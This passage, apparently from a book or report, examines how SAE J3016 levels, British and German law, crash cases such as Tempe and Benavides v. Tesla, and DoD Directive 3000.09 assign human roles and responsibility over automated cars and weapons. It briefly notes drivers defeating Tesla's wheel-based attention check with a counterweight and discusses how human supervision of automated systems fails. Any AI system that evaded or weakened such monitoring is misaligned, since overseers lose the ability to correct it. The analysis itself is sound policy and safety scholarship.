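Carmakers, like the makers of medical software, choose the category of their own product. The categories come from J3016, a standard published by the engineering association SAE International as *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). Each of its six levels gives the person in the driver's seat a definite role, even if that person is reading messages while the car steers. Such a person is in much the same position as Colin, who signed without opening the file.

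SAE first issued the standard in 2014, and the April 2021 edition is still current. The International Organization for Standardization publishes an equivalent text, ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021). In September 2026, the British standards body listed that text as current but under review. Work on a replacement began in August 2023, according to the German project page, DIN's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*.

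### What driving consists of

J3016 builds its levels from four elements:

- The *dynamic driving task* is everything a driver does from moment to moment in traffic, including steering, accelerating, braking, watching the surroundings, planning manoeuvres and signalling. It excludes choosing the destination and the time of travel.
- *Object and event detection and response* is the part of that task that consists of noticing a pedestrian or a red light, recognising what it is and reacting to it.
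- *Fallback* is the response when the system fails or reaches its limits. Someone or something has to resume driving or bring the car to a stable stop, for example on the hard shoulder.
- The *operational design domain* is the set of conditions for which the manufacturer designed the system, such as motorways in slow traffic and fair weather.

Each level answers the question of who does what.

| Level | Steering and speed | Detection and response | Fallback | Conditions | Person in the driver's seat |
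|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No automation | Person | Person | Person | Not applicable | Driver |
| 1: Driver assistance | One each | Person | Person | Limited | Driver |
| 2: Partial automation | System | Person | Person | Limited | Driver |
| 3: Conditional automation | System | System | Person | Limited | Fallback-ready user |
| 4: High automation | System | System | System | Limited | Passenger |
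| 5: Full automation | System | System | System | Unlimited | Passenger |

The levels apply to each feature rather than to the whole car. One car can have a Level 2 motorway assistant, a Level 3 feature for traffic jams and a Level 4 feature that parks it, so the same person can be a driver, a fallback-ready user and a passenger on a single trip. Anyone investigating a crash therefore has to find out which feature was on at the time. Automatic emergency braking has no level, because it intervenes only for a moment and leaves the driver's role unchanged.

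The level numbers are labels and don't rank the systems by quality. A Level 4 shuttle on a fenced track can be much simpler than a Level 3 car on open roads in the rain. But the level does affect who decides when the person takes over. A Level 3 system hands over control as soon as the person asks, whereas a Level 4 system may delay, for instance until the car is out of a tight bend.

### A role is what the design expects

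SAE International defines a person's role as what they are expected to do under the system's design, which may differ from what they actually do. In its example, a driver who uses adaptive cruise control and stops watching the road "still has the role of driver, even while s/he is neglecting it". Likewise, someone who falls asleep at Level 3 is still the fallback-ready user, although they can no longer respond.

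The second example is a little awkward because J3016 defines a fallback-ready user as someone who *is* receptive to a request to take over, and a sleeping person isn't. The two passages are consistent only if the definition, too, describes what the design expects.

The manufacturer assigns the level according to its design intent, and SAE accepts that no test could conclusively verify the level. A Level 5 feature remains Level 5 even if it fails on one road, and a Level 2 feature remains Level 2 even if its users stop watching. The roles depend on the design and the instructions the manufacturer gives to users, so J3016, like the IMDRF categories, is based on what the manufacturer declares.

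This is a sensible way to define a role, because if drivers stopped being drivers when they looked at their phones, negligence would release them from the duty they had neglected. But the level therefore establishes only role responsibility. It does not determine who caused a crash, who deserves blame for it, or whether the role is reasonable. Porter and colleagues ask that a role be achievable with the support available, but J3016 has no such condition. A manufacturer could design a system that makes it very hard for drivers to pay attention and still call it Level 2, as long as the manual tells them to stay attentive.

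SAE describes its driving levels as "descriptive and informative, rather than normative, and technical rather than legal", and warns that words such as "driver" may mean something else in law. It advises against saying that a driver "has control", since engineers and lawyers use "control" differently. The standard imposes no requirements, so a carmaker that reports a feature as Level 4 has not shown that the feature is safe. Legislators and courts have to set the norms.

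### Level 2: the system steers and a person watches

At Level 2 the system steers, accelerates and brakes, but it cannot recognise or respond to some events. The driver has to notice these and act, with or without a warning. In the terms used for other systems, this person is on the loop for steering and speed, but J3016 simply calls them the driver.

Suppliers sometimes advertise "Level 2-plus" for products that seem to need little watching. Barbara Wendling, who chaired the J3016 committee, rejected the term in a 2021 interview with SAE International. In her view, a car that performs the whole driving task except when it makes a mistake is simply Level 2, because the person still has to pay attention. Even a system that fails once in 10,000 kilometres needs someone to watch the whole way, because nobody knows beforehand where it will fail.

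Users of a system of this kind learn to stop watching, because each uneventful trip gives them a reason to trust it and automation bias adds to that trust. J3016 describes user monitoring as a countermeasure to misuse, including over-reliance from complacency, and as most useful at Levels 2 and 3, but does not require it at any level.

Carmakers have monitored drivers mainly with steering-wheel sensors, which detect touch or torque, and cameras, which follow the driver's face and sometimes the eyes. Wendling pointed out that people had defeated Tesla's wheel-based check by hanging a counterweight on the wheel, and that some had left the driver's seat altogether. General Motors' Super Cruise, also a Level 2 system, uses a camera and switches itself off if the driver isn't attentive enough. Hands on the wheel are weak evidence that a driver is supervising. A camera gives better evidence, though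 a driver can look at the road while thinking about something else.

### Level 3: the person may look away

At Level 3 the system also detects and responds to everything within its operational design domain. The person no longer has to supervise it but must remain *receptive*, which means able to turn their attention to a request to take over or to an obvious fault such as a burst tyre. J3016 compares this with noticing a fire alarm, which someone can do without having monitored it.

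After the request, the system keeps driving for "at least several seconds". J3016 gives no exact figure. Under UN Regulation 157, which governs automated lane keeping in many countries, if the driver doesn't respond, the car generally waits at least ten seconds from the start of the request before it begins a manoeuvre to stop safely.

In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (2019), Zhang and colleagues combined 129 experiments and found that drivers took an average of about 2.7 seconds to take over from the automation. Drivers took longer if they were holding a device or doing a visual task, and responded faster in urgent situations. At 130 kilometres an hour, a car covers about 100 metres in 2.7 seconds and about 360 metres in ten seconds.

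The average takeover time is a poor guide to safety because the slow responses cause the danger. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton had 26 people take over control in a driving simulator when there was no emergency. Their times ranged from about 2 to 26 seconds. Some of the slow participants may have seen no need to hurry, but a ten-second limit would have been too short for the slowest response.

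Takeover time also usually ends when the person touches the controls, even if they are not yet driving well. In *Transition to manual* (2014), Merat and colleagues found that drivers in a simulator needed around 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their steering after taking over. In *"Take over!"* (2013), Gold and colleagues found that people given five seconds' warning reacted sooner than those given seven, but generally made worse decisions. So a person can take over within the time limit and still not know enough about the traffic to choose sensibly between braking and changing lanes. For these few seconds, they have the authority and the controls but only part of the epistemic access that Sterz and colleagues require.

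For this reason, Level 3 makes sense only if the system doesn't hand over emergencies. Wendling said that the car has to manage everything that is safety- and time-critical, and pass control to the person afterwards. If the person ignores a request to take over, the car may also be designed to stop in its lane. A stationary car on a motorway is dangerous, but less so than a moving car that nobody is driving.

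### How British and German law use these roles

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes its main distinction, between self-driving vehicles and others, at nearly the same point as the boundary between SAE Levels 2 and 3, though it doesn't adopt those levels. A vehicle can count as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without a person controlling it, or monitoring it in order to intervene immediately. A Level 2 system fails this test, however good it is, because the driver has to monitor it.

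When an authorised feature is driving, the person in a position to take control is the *user-in-charge*. The Act gives this person immunity from criminal liability for the way the vehicle drives. If the car runs a red light while they are watching a film, they are not guilty of that offence. They keep other duties, such as insuring the car. If the system issues a *transition demand* (a request to take over), the immunity ends after a set period, and the person is then legally responsible as a driver, whether or not they have taken the wheel.

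The Act also gives a company the duties it takes away from the person. Every authorised vehicle must have an *authorised self-driving entity*, often the manufacturer, which must ensure the vehicle still meets the test. Regulators can fine the company or withdraw the authorisation, and it is an offence to withhold safety information or give false information. The Act also restricts marketing that could mislead people into believing a car drives itself.

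Compensation is handled separately, under a 2018 Act. The insurer pays the victim of a crash that an automated vehicle caused while driving itself, and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault. The victim doesn't have to prove that the software was defective. The government planned to bring the full system under the 2024 Act into force in the second half of 2027, so courts have not had a chance to test the immunity.

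Under Germany's 2017 amendment to its Road Traffic Act, whoever switches on a highly or fully automated driving function and uses it to drive is still legally the driver, even while not steering. The driver may turn away from the traffic but must remain ready to perceive what is happening. They must take over without delay when the system signals them to, or when obvious circumstances show that the function can no longer be used as intended.

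A German driver who watches a film on the motorway, as the manufacturer allows, may have done nothing wrong if the software causes a crash. The law presumes the driver is at fault, but the driver can rebut this by showing they used the software properly. The *keeper* of the vehicle, usually its owner, is liable without fault, and compulsory insurance covers the damage, so the victim is paid whether or not the driver was at fault. The insurer can pursue the manufacturer if the product was defective.

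| Situation | Britain | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Software causes a crash while the person properly looks away | User-in-charge is immune from prosecution for the driving | Driver can show absence of fault |
| Person ignores a request to take over until the time runs out | Immunity ends | Driver has breached the duty to take over |
| Who pays the victim first | Insurer, under the 2018 Act | Usually the keeper's insurer |

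The British rule is clearer for the person in the seat, since the immunity depends mainly on whether the feature was on and whether the transition period had ended. The German rule requires more of them, because "obvious circumstances" can oblige them to act without any request. A court would have to decide how obvious something can be to a person whom the law allows to look elsewhere. But if the British transition period is too short for ordinary people, the law will make them responsible again before they are able to take over.

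### The test driver in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's automated driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber employed Rafaela Vasquez, the only person in the car, to supervise it. A television show was streaming on her phone, and she looked up about a second before the impact.

According to the National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 report on the crash, the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the car hit her. It classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and each change disrupted its prediction of where she was going. The software did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking for when Uber's system was driving, and had programmed a one-second delay before hard braking to reduce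 false alarms.

J3016 is little help in identifying Vasquez's role, because its levels describe the finished product, not who has to prevent a crash during development. SAE International holds that a feature designed for Level 4 is still Level 4 on a test vehicle, even if a test driver has to supervise it. Uber was developing a car that would need no driver, so by design intent the system was Level 4, where the person in the seat is a passenger. Yet Vasquez's whole job was to watch the road and intervene, a role that came from her employer and the state of the prototype.

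The safety board found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road because her phone had distracted her. It also found that Uber had assessed the risks inadequately, supervised its operators poorly and done too little about their tendency to become complacent. Uber had reduced the number of people in each test car from two to one. Its managers could review recordings of the operators but rarely did.

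In 2019, prosecutors found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide the following year. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser offence, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Critics see her as an example of what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a moral crumple zone, a person who absorbs the blame for a system they only partly controlled.

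Vasquez deserves some of the blame. She had a clear view, working brakes and, unlike Meera, enough time to do what the job required at any given moment. But the job also required her to stay alert for hours in a car that usually drove without her help, and Uber was in the best position to know how people cope with that. Under the tracing condition, both she and Uber are responsible, but the criminal case dealt only with her. Her plea settled her own liability without settling who was responsible for the death.

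### Benavides v. Tesla

In the Tempe case, the person in the car worked for the company that built the system, but the first federal jury verdict on a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, a Level 2 system, concerned an ordinary customer. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that George McGee was driving a Model S in Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019 when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the SUV, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

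At Level 2, McGee was clearly the driver, even while he was bending down for a phone. He settled with the plaintiffs, who went to trial against Tesla in 2025, arguing that the car was defective and its warnings inadequate. Tesla replied that McGee was to blame, and in a heading of its post-trial motion called him "the Sole Cause of Plaintiffs' Injuries" (Tesla, 2025).

The plaintiffs argued that the car should have had three further technologies, which the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) lists in order to dispute them:

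- *geofencing*, which would have prevented McGee from using Autopilot on that road;
- a camera to check that he was paying attention;
- automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane.

None of these follows from the car's level. Under J3016, Level 3 and 4 features enforce the limits of their operational design domain, but Level 2 features need not. Monitoring the driver is optional, and emergency braking is outside the classification. Tesla could therefore have sold a car that fully met the definition of Level 2 but was still defective.

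In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). The law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025) gives the full compensation as $59 million for Benavides's death and $70 million for Angulo's injuries. Tesla owes a third of this:

0.33 × ($59 million + $70 million) ≈ $42.6 million.

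The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. Tesla has to pay almost three quarters of all the money awarded, although it had only a third of the fault, because only the compensation is divided among those who caused the loss. Punitive damages punish conduct, and the jury could think that Tesla's conduct was worse than its share in this crash.

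The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that the award has no legal basis, partly because the jury found the driver primarily responsible. But a smaller share of the cause doesn't by itself make someone's conduct less reprehensible. A company that knowingly sold a dangerous product to a reckless buyer might have a small share in the resulting accident and still deserve punishment. Whether Tesla did anything like this is a separate question, on which its supporters have stronger arguments.

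One argument is that Florida law judges a product by what was technically possible when the company made it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and its allies say that the three technologies were not customary in 2019, and that the plaintiffs identified no 2019 car that would have prevented the crash. They add that braking for objects outside the lane could make cars brake for nonexistent hazards and cause other collisions. They also say McGee had his foot on the accelerator and was overriding the car's assistance, so no ordinary buyer would have expected the car to take control back from him.

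The argument from custom is weaker for geofencing and cameras than for braking. General Motors had already introduced Super Cruise in 2017 with a camera that monitored the driver, and had restricted it to mapped highways, so it would not have worked on that road. Whether a similar restriction on Autopilot would have saved Benavides depends on whether McGee would still have reached for the phone on the floor in a car he knew he had to steer himself.

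Tesla instructed drivers to pay attention, but Hanson Bridgett notes that the company also made bold claims in its descriptions of Autopilot. Under J3016, the instructions help define the driver's role. If a manufacturer also advertises that the car hardly needs a driver, the driver's formal role stays the same but becomes harder to perform. After the trial, Tesla objected that the judge should not have admitted statements by its chief executive, Elon Musk, as evidence.

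Electrek reports that in October 2025 the judge sanctioned Tesla for "willful" and "deliberate" violations. Tesla had told the plaintiffs that certain crash data did not exist, but an outside researcher recovered them. Such data record whether the system was on, what it had detected and what the driver was doing. If only the manufacturer can read them, it has the best chance of proving the driver at fault.

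Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the trial evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, and the case was still pending there in August, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026). The appeals court could remove the punitive damages without changing the division of fault. Even if it overturned the whole verdict, the case would have shown that a jury can accept that the person behind the wheel was the driver and still hold the manufacturer responsible for how it designed the driver's role.

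### Remote assistants and cars without drivers

In 2026 Tesla still sold its consumer system as "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", and the person in the driver's seat had to watch the road, as at Level 2. Tesla also started a taxi service in Austin in June 2025. An employee rode in the front passenger seat and could stop the car but had no steering wheel. In January 2026 Tesla began offering some rides without the employee. Alphabet's Waymo carries paying passengers in several American cities with nobody in the driver's seat. In such cars everyone on board is a passenger, but people elsewhere can still affect what the car does.

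J3016 originally barely covered these people. *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (Eley, King and colleagues, 2024) describes how later editions added fleet operations and remote assistance centres. The 2021 edition distinguishes a *remote driver*, who steers, brakes or accelerates from a distance, from a *remote assistant*, who gives the car information or advice when it meets a situation it can't manage. The car still does all the driving when a remote assistant helps it.

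Wendling's example is a driverless car stuck behind a double-parked vehicle, which it can pass only by crossing a double yellow line into oncoming traffic. If someone in the operations centre steers the car round the vehicle with a joystick, that is remote driving, and the system is Level 3. If the person sends instructions and the car carries out the manoeuvre itself, that is remote assistance, and the system is Level 4.

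This distinction is useful to engineers, because a lost connection is much more dangerous when someone is steering through it. It is less useful for finding who decided. In another of J3016's examples, a car stops for an object in its lane. A remote assistant looks through the cameras, identifies the object as an empty bag and tells the car to proceed. Suppose the assistant is wrong, and the bag contains something that injures a cyclist when the car hits it. The system performed the entire driving task, and J3016 doesn't count the assistant as driving, but the assistant made the decision that led to the injury.

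Companies can arrange the work so that this happens less often. Waymo explained in *Fleet response* (2024) that its cars send questions to remote staff but treat the answers as one source of information among others, and can reject them. That reduces the effect of a careless answer, at least when the car's sensors contradict it. But when the car has stopped because it can't interpret its sensor data, it has little information to check the answer against.

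The roles can also be reversed, so that the car proposes a manoeuvre and the assistant only has to confirm it. An assistant who confirms hundreds of proposals a day could end up approving them the way Meera approves stopped payments. German law partly addresses this. Amendments made in 2021 allow driverless vehicles in approved areas if a natural person acts as *technical supervisor*, who can switch off the vehicle and approve a manoeuvre it proposes. The supervisor must assess the manoeuvre first, and is obliged to approve it only if the vehicle's data make an assessment possible and the manoeuvre would not endanger traffic.

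The supervisor doesn't become the driver by doing this. The keeper is still liable without fault, and must carry insurance that also covers the supervisor. In Britain, a licensed operator will have duties for journeys without a user-in-charge. California police previously had nobody to cite when a driverless car broke a traffic rule, but since July 2026 they have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer.

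## How military doctrine classifies weapons and assigns judgment

A military officer who approves a target that software has found plays a role similar to that of a remote assistant who confirms a driverless car's manoeuvre. The US rules that come closest to governing this officer are in the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), or Directive 3000.09. The department, which now also calls itself the Department of War, first issued the directive in 2012. The directive binds the armed forces, whereas the driving levels impose no requirements on anyone, but it is internal policy that the department can rewrite.

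### Who selects the target

The directive classifies a weapon by who selects its targets once someone has activated it. Selecting means identifying an individual target or a specific group of targets for attack.

- A *semi-autonomous* weapon is intended to attack only targets that an operator has selected.
- An *autonomous* weapon can select and attack targets without further intervention by an operator.
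- An *operator-supervised autonomous* weapon also selects its own targets, but its design lets operators stop an attack before it does unacceptable damage.

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches these classes to the three positions in the loop. The class also affects whether a weapon needs a special review by senior officials.

| Class | Who selects the targets | Operator's position | Senior review |
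|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Operator | In the loop | Not required |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | Weapon | On the loop | Required, except for certain defensive uses |
| Other autonomous | Weapon | Out of the loop | Required, except for non-lethal means such as jamming used against objects |

A semi-autonomous weapon can automate everything except the selection of targets. It may find and identify potential targets, draw the operator's attention to them, rank the ones the operator has selected, time the shot and steer itself to the target. Suppose a drone marks a vehicle on a screen as an enemy rocket launcher and requests confirmation. One operator studies the picture for five minutes and confirms. Another confirms within two seconds, as with every earlier request. Under the definition, which tests for formal authority, both operators have selected the target, so the drone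 is semi-autonomous in either case.

An operator can also select a group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) says the department does not make clear how narrow the group has to be, or whether "any armored vehicle" would qualify, but the directive's glossary answers this by excluding general classes of targets and even a particular model of tank. The article has a better example, in which a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones then search the area for single tanks that may have belonged to the formation, it is unclear whether the commander or the drones selected those tanks.

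The definitions also differ in that an autonomous weapon is one that *can* select targets, while a semi-autonomous one is *intended* to attack only what an operator has selected. Many weapons fit both definitions. Just Security describes Anduril's Altius drones, which can recognise and track targets and coordinate attacks as a group. The company has marketed them as having an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final decision to attack, which puts the operator in the loop. Under the directive, the classification of such weapons depends mostly on intent. A semi-autonomous weapon is exempt from the senior review if it has no mode in which its makers or users intend it to act autonomously. Commanders must return for approval before using it that way.

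Outsiders can rarely check intent. A 2021 UN report described forces in Libya using the Turkish Kargu-2 drone against retreating fighters and supply convoys without a data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drone had acted autonomously. Its manufacturer, STM, disputes this and says a human operator carries out the drone's precision strikes. The same hardware could work either way, so the weapon's class would depend on how someone set it up that day.

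The senior review takes place before formal development and again before the forces receive the weapon. Three officials, including the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, must approve the weapon each time, although the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that in March 2019, more than six years after the directive first appeared, a Pentagon spokesperson said no weapon had yet been required to go through the review. This may mean that nobody was developing such weapons, or that developers preferred to keep a person's approval in the design because that exempted the weapon from review.

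### Judgment without a human in the loop

All three classes must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive also defines weapons that select their own targets and sets out how to get them approved, though many people take the requirement to mean that a human must approve each attack. Those provisions are hard to reconcile with a Defense Department official's statement in June 2026, reported in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the forces use autonomous capabilities. The official may have counted a human as in the loop if one sent the weapon out.

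According to the Congressional Research Service, judgment over the use of force means human involvement in the broader decisions of how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and does not require manual control of it. A US government paper from 2018 calls "appropriate" a flexible term, because the right amount of judgment varies with the weapon, the type of warfare and even the function within a single weapon. A ship's captain who switches on an automatic missile defence for half an hour in an empty stretch of sea has exercised judgment over everything the system then shoots at. Wood defends this kind of advance control for weapons that nobody can call back.

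The requirement is flexibly worded but still has some content. The weapon must complete its attacks within a time and an area that match the commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must stop or request further input. Trained operators must be able to understand its controls and see its status. Before the weapon is fielded, reviewing officials must verify that training and doctrine explain its limits in realistic conditions. These demands are much the same as those of the tracing condition, because they put someone in a position to understand what the weapon will do.

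But the design only has to *allow* judgment. If the second drone operator has a clear picture, ample time and a working "reject" button, the design meets this requirement even if the operator never looks. A separate provision requires people who authorise, direct or operate these weapons to do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war. An operator who confirms targets without looking at them breaches that duty, but the breach doesn't change the weapon's class.

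### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Supervision of the US Army's Patriot air defence system failed in two early cases during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 23 March, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. On 2 April, another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The system had classified his aircraft as a ballistic missile.

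Paul Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the 2012 directive, describes both cases in his book *Army of None* (2018). The first crew decided to fire. The second battery was in automatic mode, with its launchers on standby as a precaution. An officer ordered the launchers made ready, apparently without realising that the system would then fire by itself. On the ten-level scale, the first battery was at about level 5 and the second at level 6 or above. Moving the default made little difference, because no human corrected the classification in either case.

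The British board of inquiry into the loss of the Tornado found that the crew that shot it down had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Their training had focused more on recognising generic threats than on spotting false alarms. The aircraft's identification signal, which should have marked it as friendly, had probably failed. The crew had the authority and the means to hold fire, but little of the information they needed to recognise that they should. Since they believed a missile was coming at them, waiting for more information also seemed dangerous.

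A Defense Science Board task force reported in 2005 that the Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that the army had trained its operators to trust the software. That approach suits a battery facing a mass of incoming missiles, but many friendly aircraft were flying over Iraq. Coalition forces flew about 41,000 sorties, so two shootdowns amount to roughly one per 20,000 flights. An operator could have seen the system behave correctly throughout the war and come to trust it more.

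Directive 3000.09 exempts operator-supervised weapons from its senior review if they defend bases and crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks and select objects, not people, as targets. The Patriot is used for this kind of defense. The exemption is reasonable insofar as nobody can deliberate over a missile that will arrive in seconds, and the weapons must still pass the ordinary tests. But it relies on the weapon to distinguish a missile from an aircraft with people in it, which the Patriot failed to do.

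### The revision ordered in 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, ordered the Secretary of War to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. It specifies little about what should change, beyond requiring the new version to respect the chain of command and fit a general policy of adopting AI faster. The memorandum also requires any AI the security agencies adopt to be "controllable", meaning that someone can monitor its operation and results and take corrective action. A human on the loop would satisfy that definition.

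As of early December, no public report of a new version was easy to find, so the January 2023 text is the latest known. The Secretary must notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of any change and explain why it was made, so legislators could learn of a revision before the public does.

The memorandum makes commanders and heads of agencies "responsible and accountable" for duties concerning free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and privacy. It doesn't establish who is responsible for a mistaken strike, so readers have to look to military law or the bills before Congress for that.

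The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill on 10 June. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the bill would write the phrase about appropriate human judgment into law and add that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". Senator Mark Kelly had pressed for such a provision, which *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes as a way to keep authority over lethal force with humans. But the clerk with 400 files a day also had authority, so giving people authority does not ensure that they actually decide.

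The more useful parts of the draft are concrete. Covered systems would have to:

- allow human supervision;
- include a way to intervene or end an attack;
- have fail-safes that restore manual control;
- give their controllers adequate monitoring data;
- keep records of the data and logic behind each selection of a target.

Applied strictly, the first two items would turn every autonomous weapon into an operator-supervised one, including those that armies want for places where radio links fail. This seems inconsistent with the committee's general support for autonomous weapons. The record-keeping would help investigators reconstruct why the software proposed a target. They would also need to know what the operator saw, and for how long, to find out whether anybody considered the proposal.

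The draft would also create a register of failures and near misses and ban letting AI decide to launch a nuclear weapon. According to NOTUS, it would forbid using AI to plan attacks unless the planning incorporates appropriate levels of human judgment. That requirement covers more than the weapon itself, but the bill doesn't specify what the judgment should consist of. The House committee's version would mostly require the Pentagon to update its own directive with these issues in mind. In *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, published in October, the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to include strong guardrails in the bill.

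Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the previous update of the directive, told NOTUS that he was not very worried about the new one, because the military has its own reasons to want reliable weapons. Commanders don't want drones that attack friendly troops, but they have less incentive to prevent errors whose victims are strangers in an enemy city. Witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September were more concerned, warning that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

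The Pentagon had changed its doctrine on choosing targets even before the President ordered the revision. *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report, based on internal documents, that the department approved a new version in April 2026 that allows for greater use of AI in designating targets. Sputnik's *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026) reports that the doctrine keeps the present rule that humans initiate actions, but raises the possibility of a later move to systems in which AI initiates them under human control. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet with an interest in making American doctrine look reckless, so its wording deserves caution. If it is accurate, the doctrine anticipates a shift from the human in the loop to the human on the loop for the choice of targets, which is also the difference between level 5 and level 6.

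The forces are also reorganising around these weapons. A Pentagon memo of 30 November set out a schedule for a new Autonomous Warfare Command, which should begin operating by October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

### Britain, the Red Cross and the UN talks

British policy resembles American policy. *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, a 2022 policy paper from the Ministry of Defence, rules out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". This involvement can mean supervising the weapon in real time or setting the limits within which it operates. Britain has opposed a new treaty, arguing that the law of war already covers these weapons. Like the Pentagon, it leaves the amount of involvement to be worked out for each weapon and each use.

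The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants states to settle more of this in advance. In 2021 it called for binding rules that would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, as well as those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. For other autonomous weapons, it proposed limits on the kinds of target, the duration, area and scale of use, and the situations of use, so that forces would use them only where civilians are absent. It also wants humans to be able to supervise these weapons and switch them off in time.

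Its reasoning starts from what the user knows. Someone who activates an autonomous weapon doesn't choose the specific target or the exact time and place of the attack, and may never learn them. A soldier who releases a weapon over a patch of desert for ten minutes can form a fair idea of what it will hit, but one who releases it over a city for a week can't, and has decided only that something will be attacked. The limits are meant to keep the user's decision specific enough to count as a decision about the attack.

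The US government replies that fixed limits could lead to more deaths. In another paper from 2018, which the Congressional Research Service cites, it argued that automated identification and guidance can make strikes more accurate and reduce harm to civilians. If a weapon distinguishes soldiers from civilians better than a frightened young soldier does, a ban on using it to target people would rule out the better option. But the ICRC also objects on ethical grounds to leaving life-and-death decisions to a machine, however accurate the machine is.

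States have discussed autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons since 2014, and in a formal group of governmental experts since 2017. In 2019 the group agreed on guiding principles, one of which is that humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use weapons, because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. Its later drafts would ban weapons that cannot comply with the law of war and regulate the others, including by requiring "context-appropriate human judgement and control". That phrase combines "judgement", the American term, with "context-appropriate", the British one, and "control", which campaigners had wanted since 2013.

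The group's mandate was to report to the convention's review conference in November 2026. The convention works by consensus, so a single state can block a binding text. Supporters of a treaty have therefore also gone to the General Assembly, where majorities decide. In 2024 it voted 166 to 3 for further consultations on autonomous weapons, but its resolutions do not bind states. The UN Secretary-General and the president of the ICRC had jointly called for a treaty by the end of 2026. According to Just Security, the main goals were still unmet in July, not least because states disagree about how to define the weapons.

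### What a commander must know

Existing law already provides ways to hold an officer responsible for an unlawful attack. The best known is *command responsibility*, under which a superior is criminally liable for crimes that subordinates commit. Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, sets out the conditions for military commanders:

1. The forces that committed the crimes were under the commander's effective command and control.
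2. The commander knew, or in the circumstances should have known, that they were committing such crimes or about to do so.
3. The commander failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent the crimes, or to have them investigated and punished.

The crimes must also result from the commander's failure to exercise control properly. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used a narrower test of knowledge. In the Čelebići case in 2001, its appeals judges held that a commander "had reason to know" only if information already in the commander's possession gave warning of the crimes. Failing to look for information was not enough. At the International Criminal Court, the pre-trial judges in the Bemba case took "should have known" to include a duty to find out.

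The choice of test matters a great deal with AI. Suppose a headquarters receives 300 nominated targets a week from its software, and one in ten is a civilian whom the system has mistaken for a fighter. A commander who has the error rate measured learns that 30 people a week are listed by mistake, and is on notice. Under the narrower test, ignorance protects a commander who never has it measured, much as it would protect Colin if "epistemic access" meant actual knowledge. That test therefore gives commanders a reason not to measure, which a duty to find out removes.

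Even so, command responsibility may not apply to either of them, because it holds commanders responsible for failing to prevent or punish crimes by their subordinates. Software cannot commit a crime. The officers who approve the 300 names may not have committed one either, because the war crime of attacking civilians requires an intention to attack civilians, and the officers may believe that each person named is a fighter.

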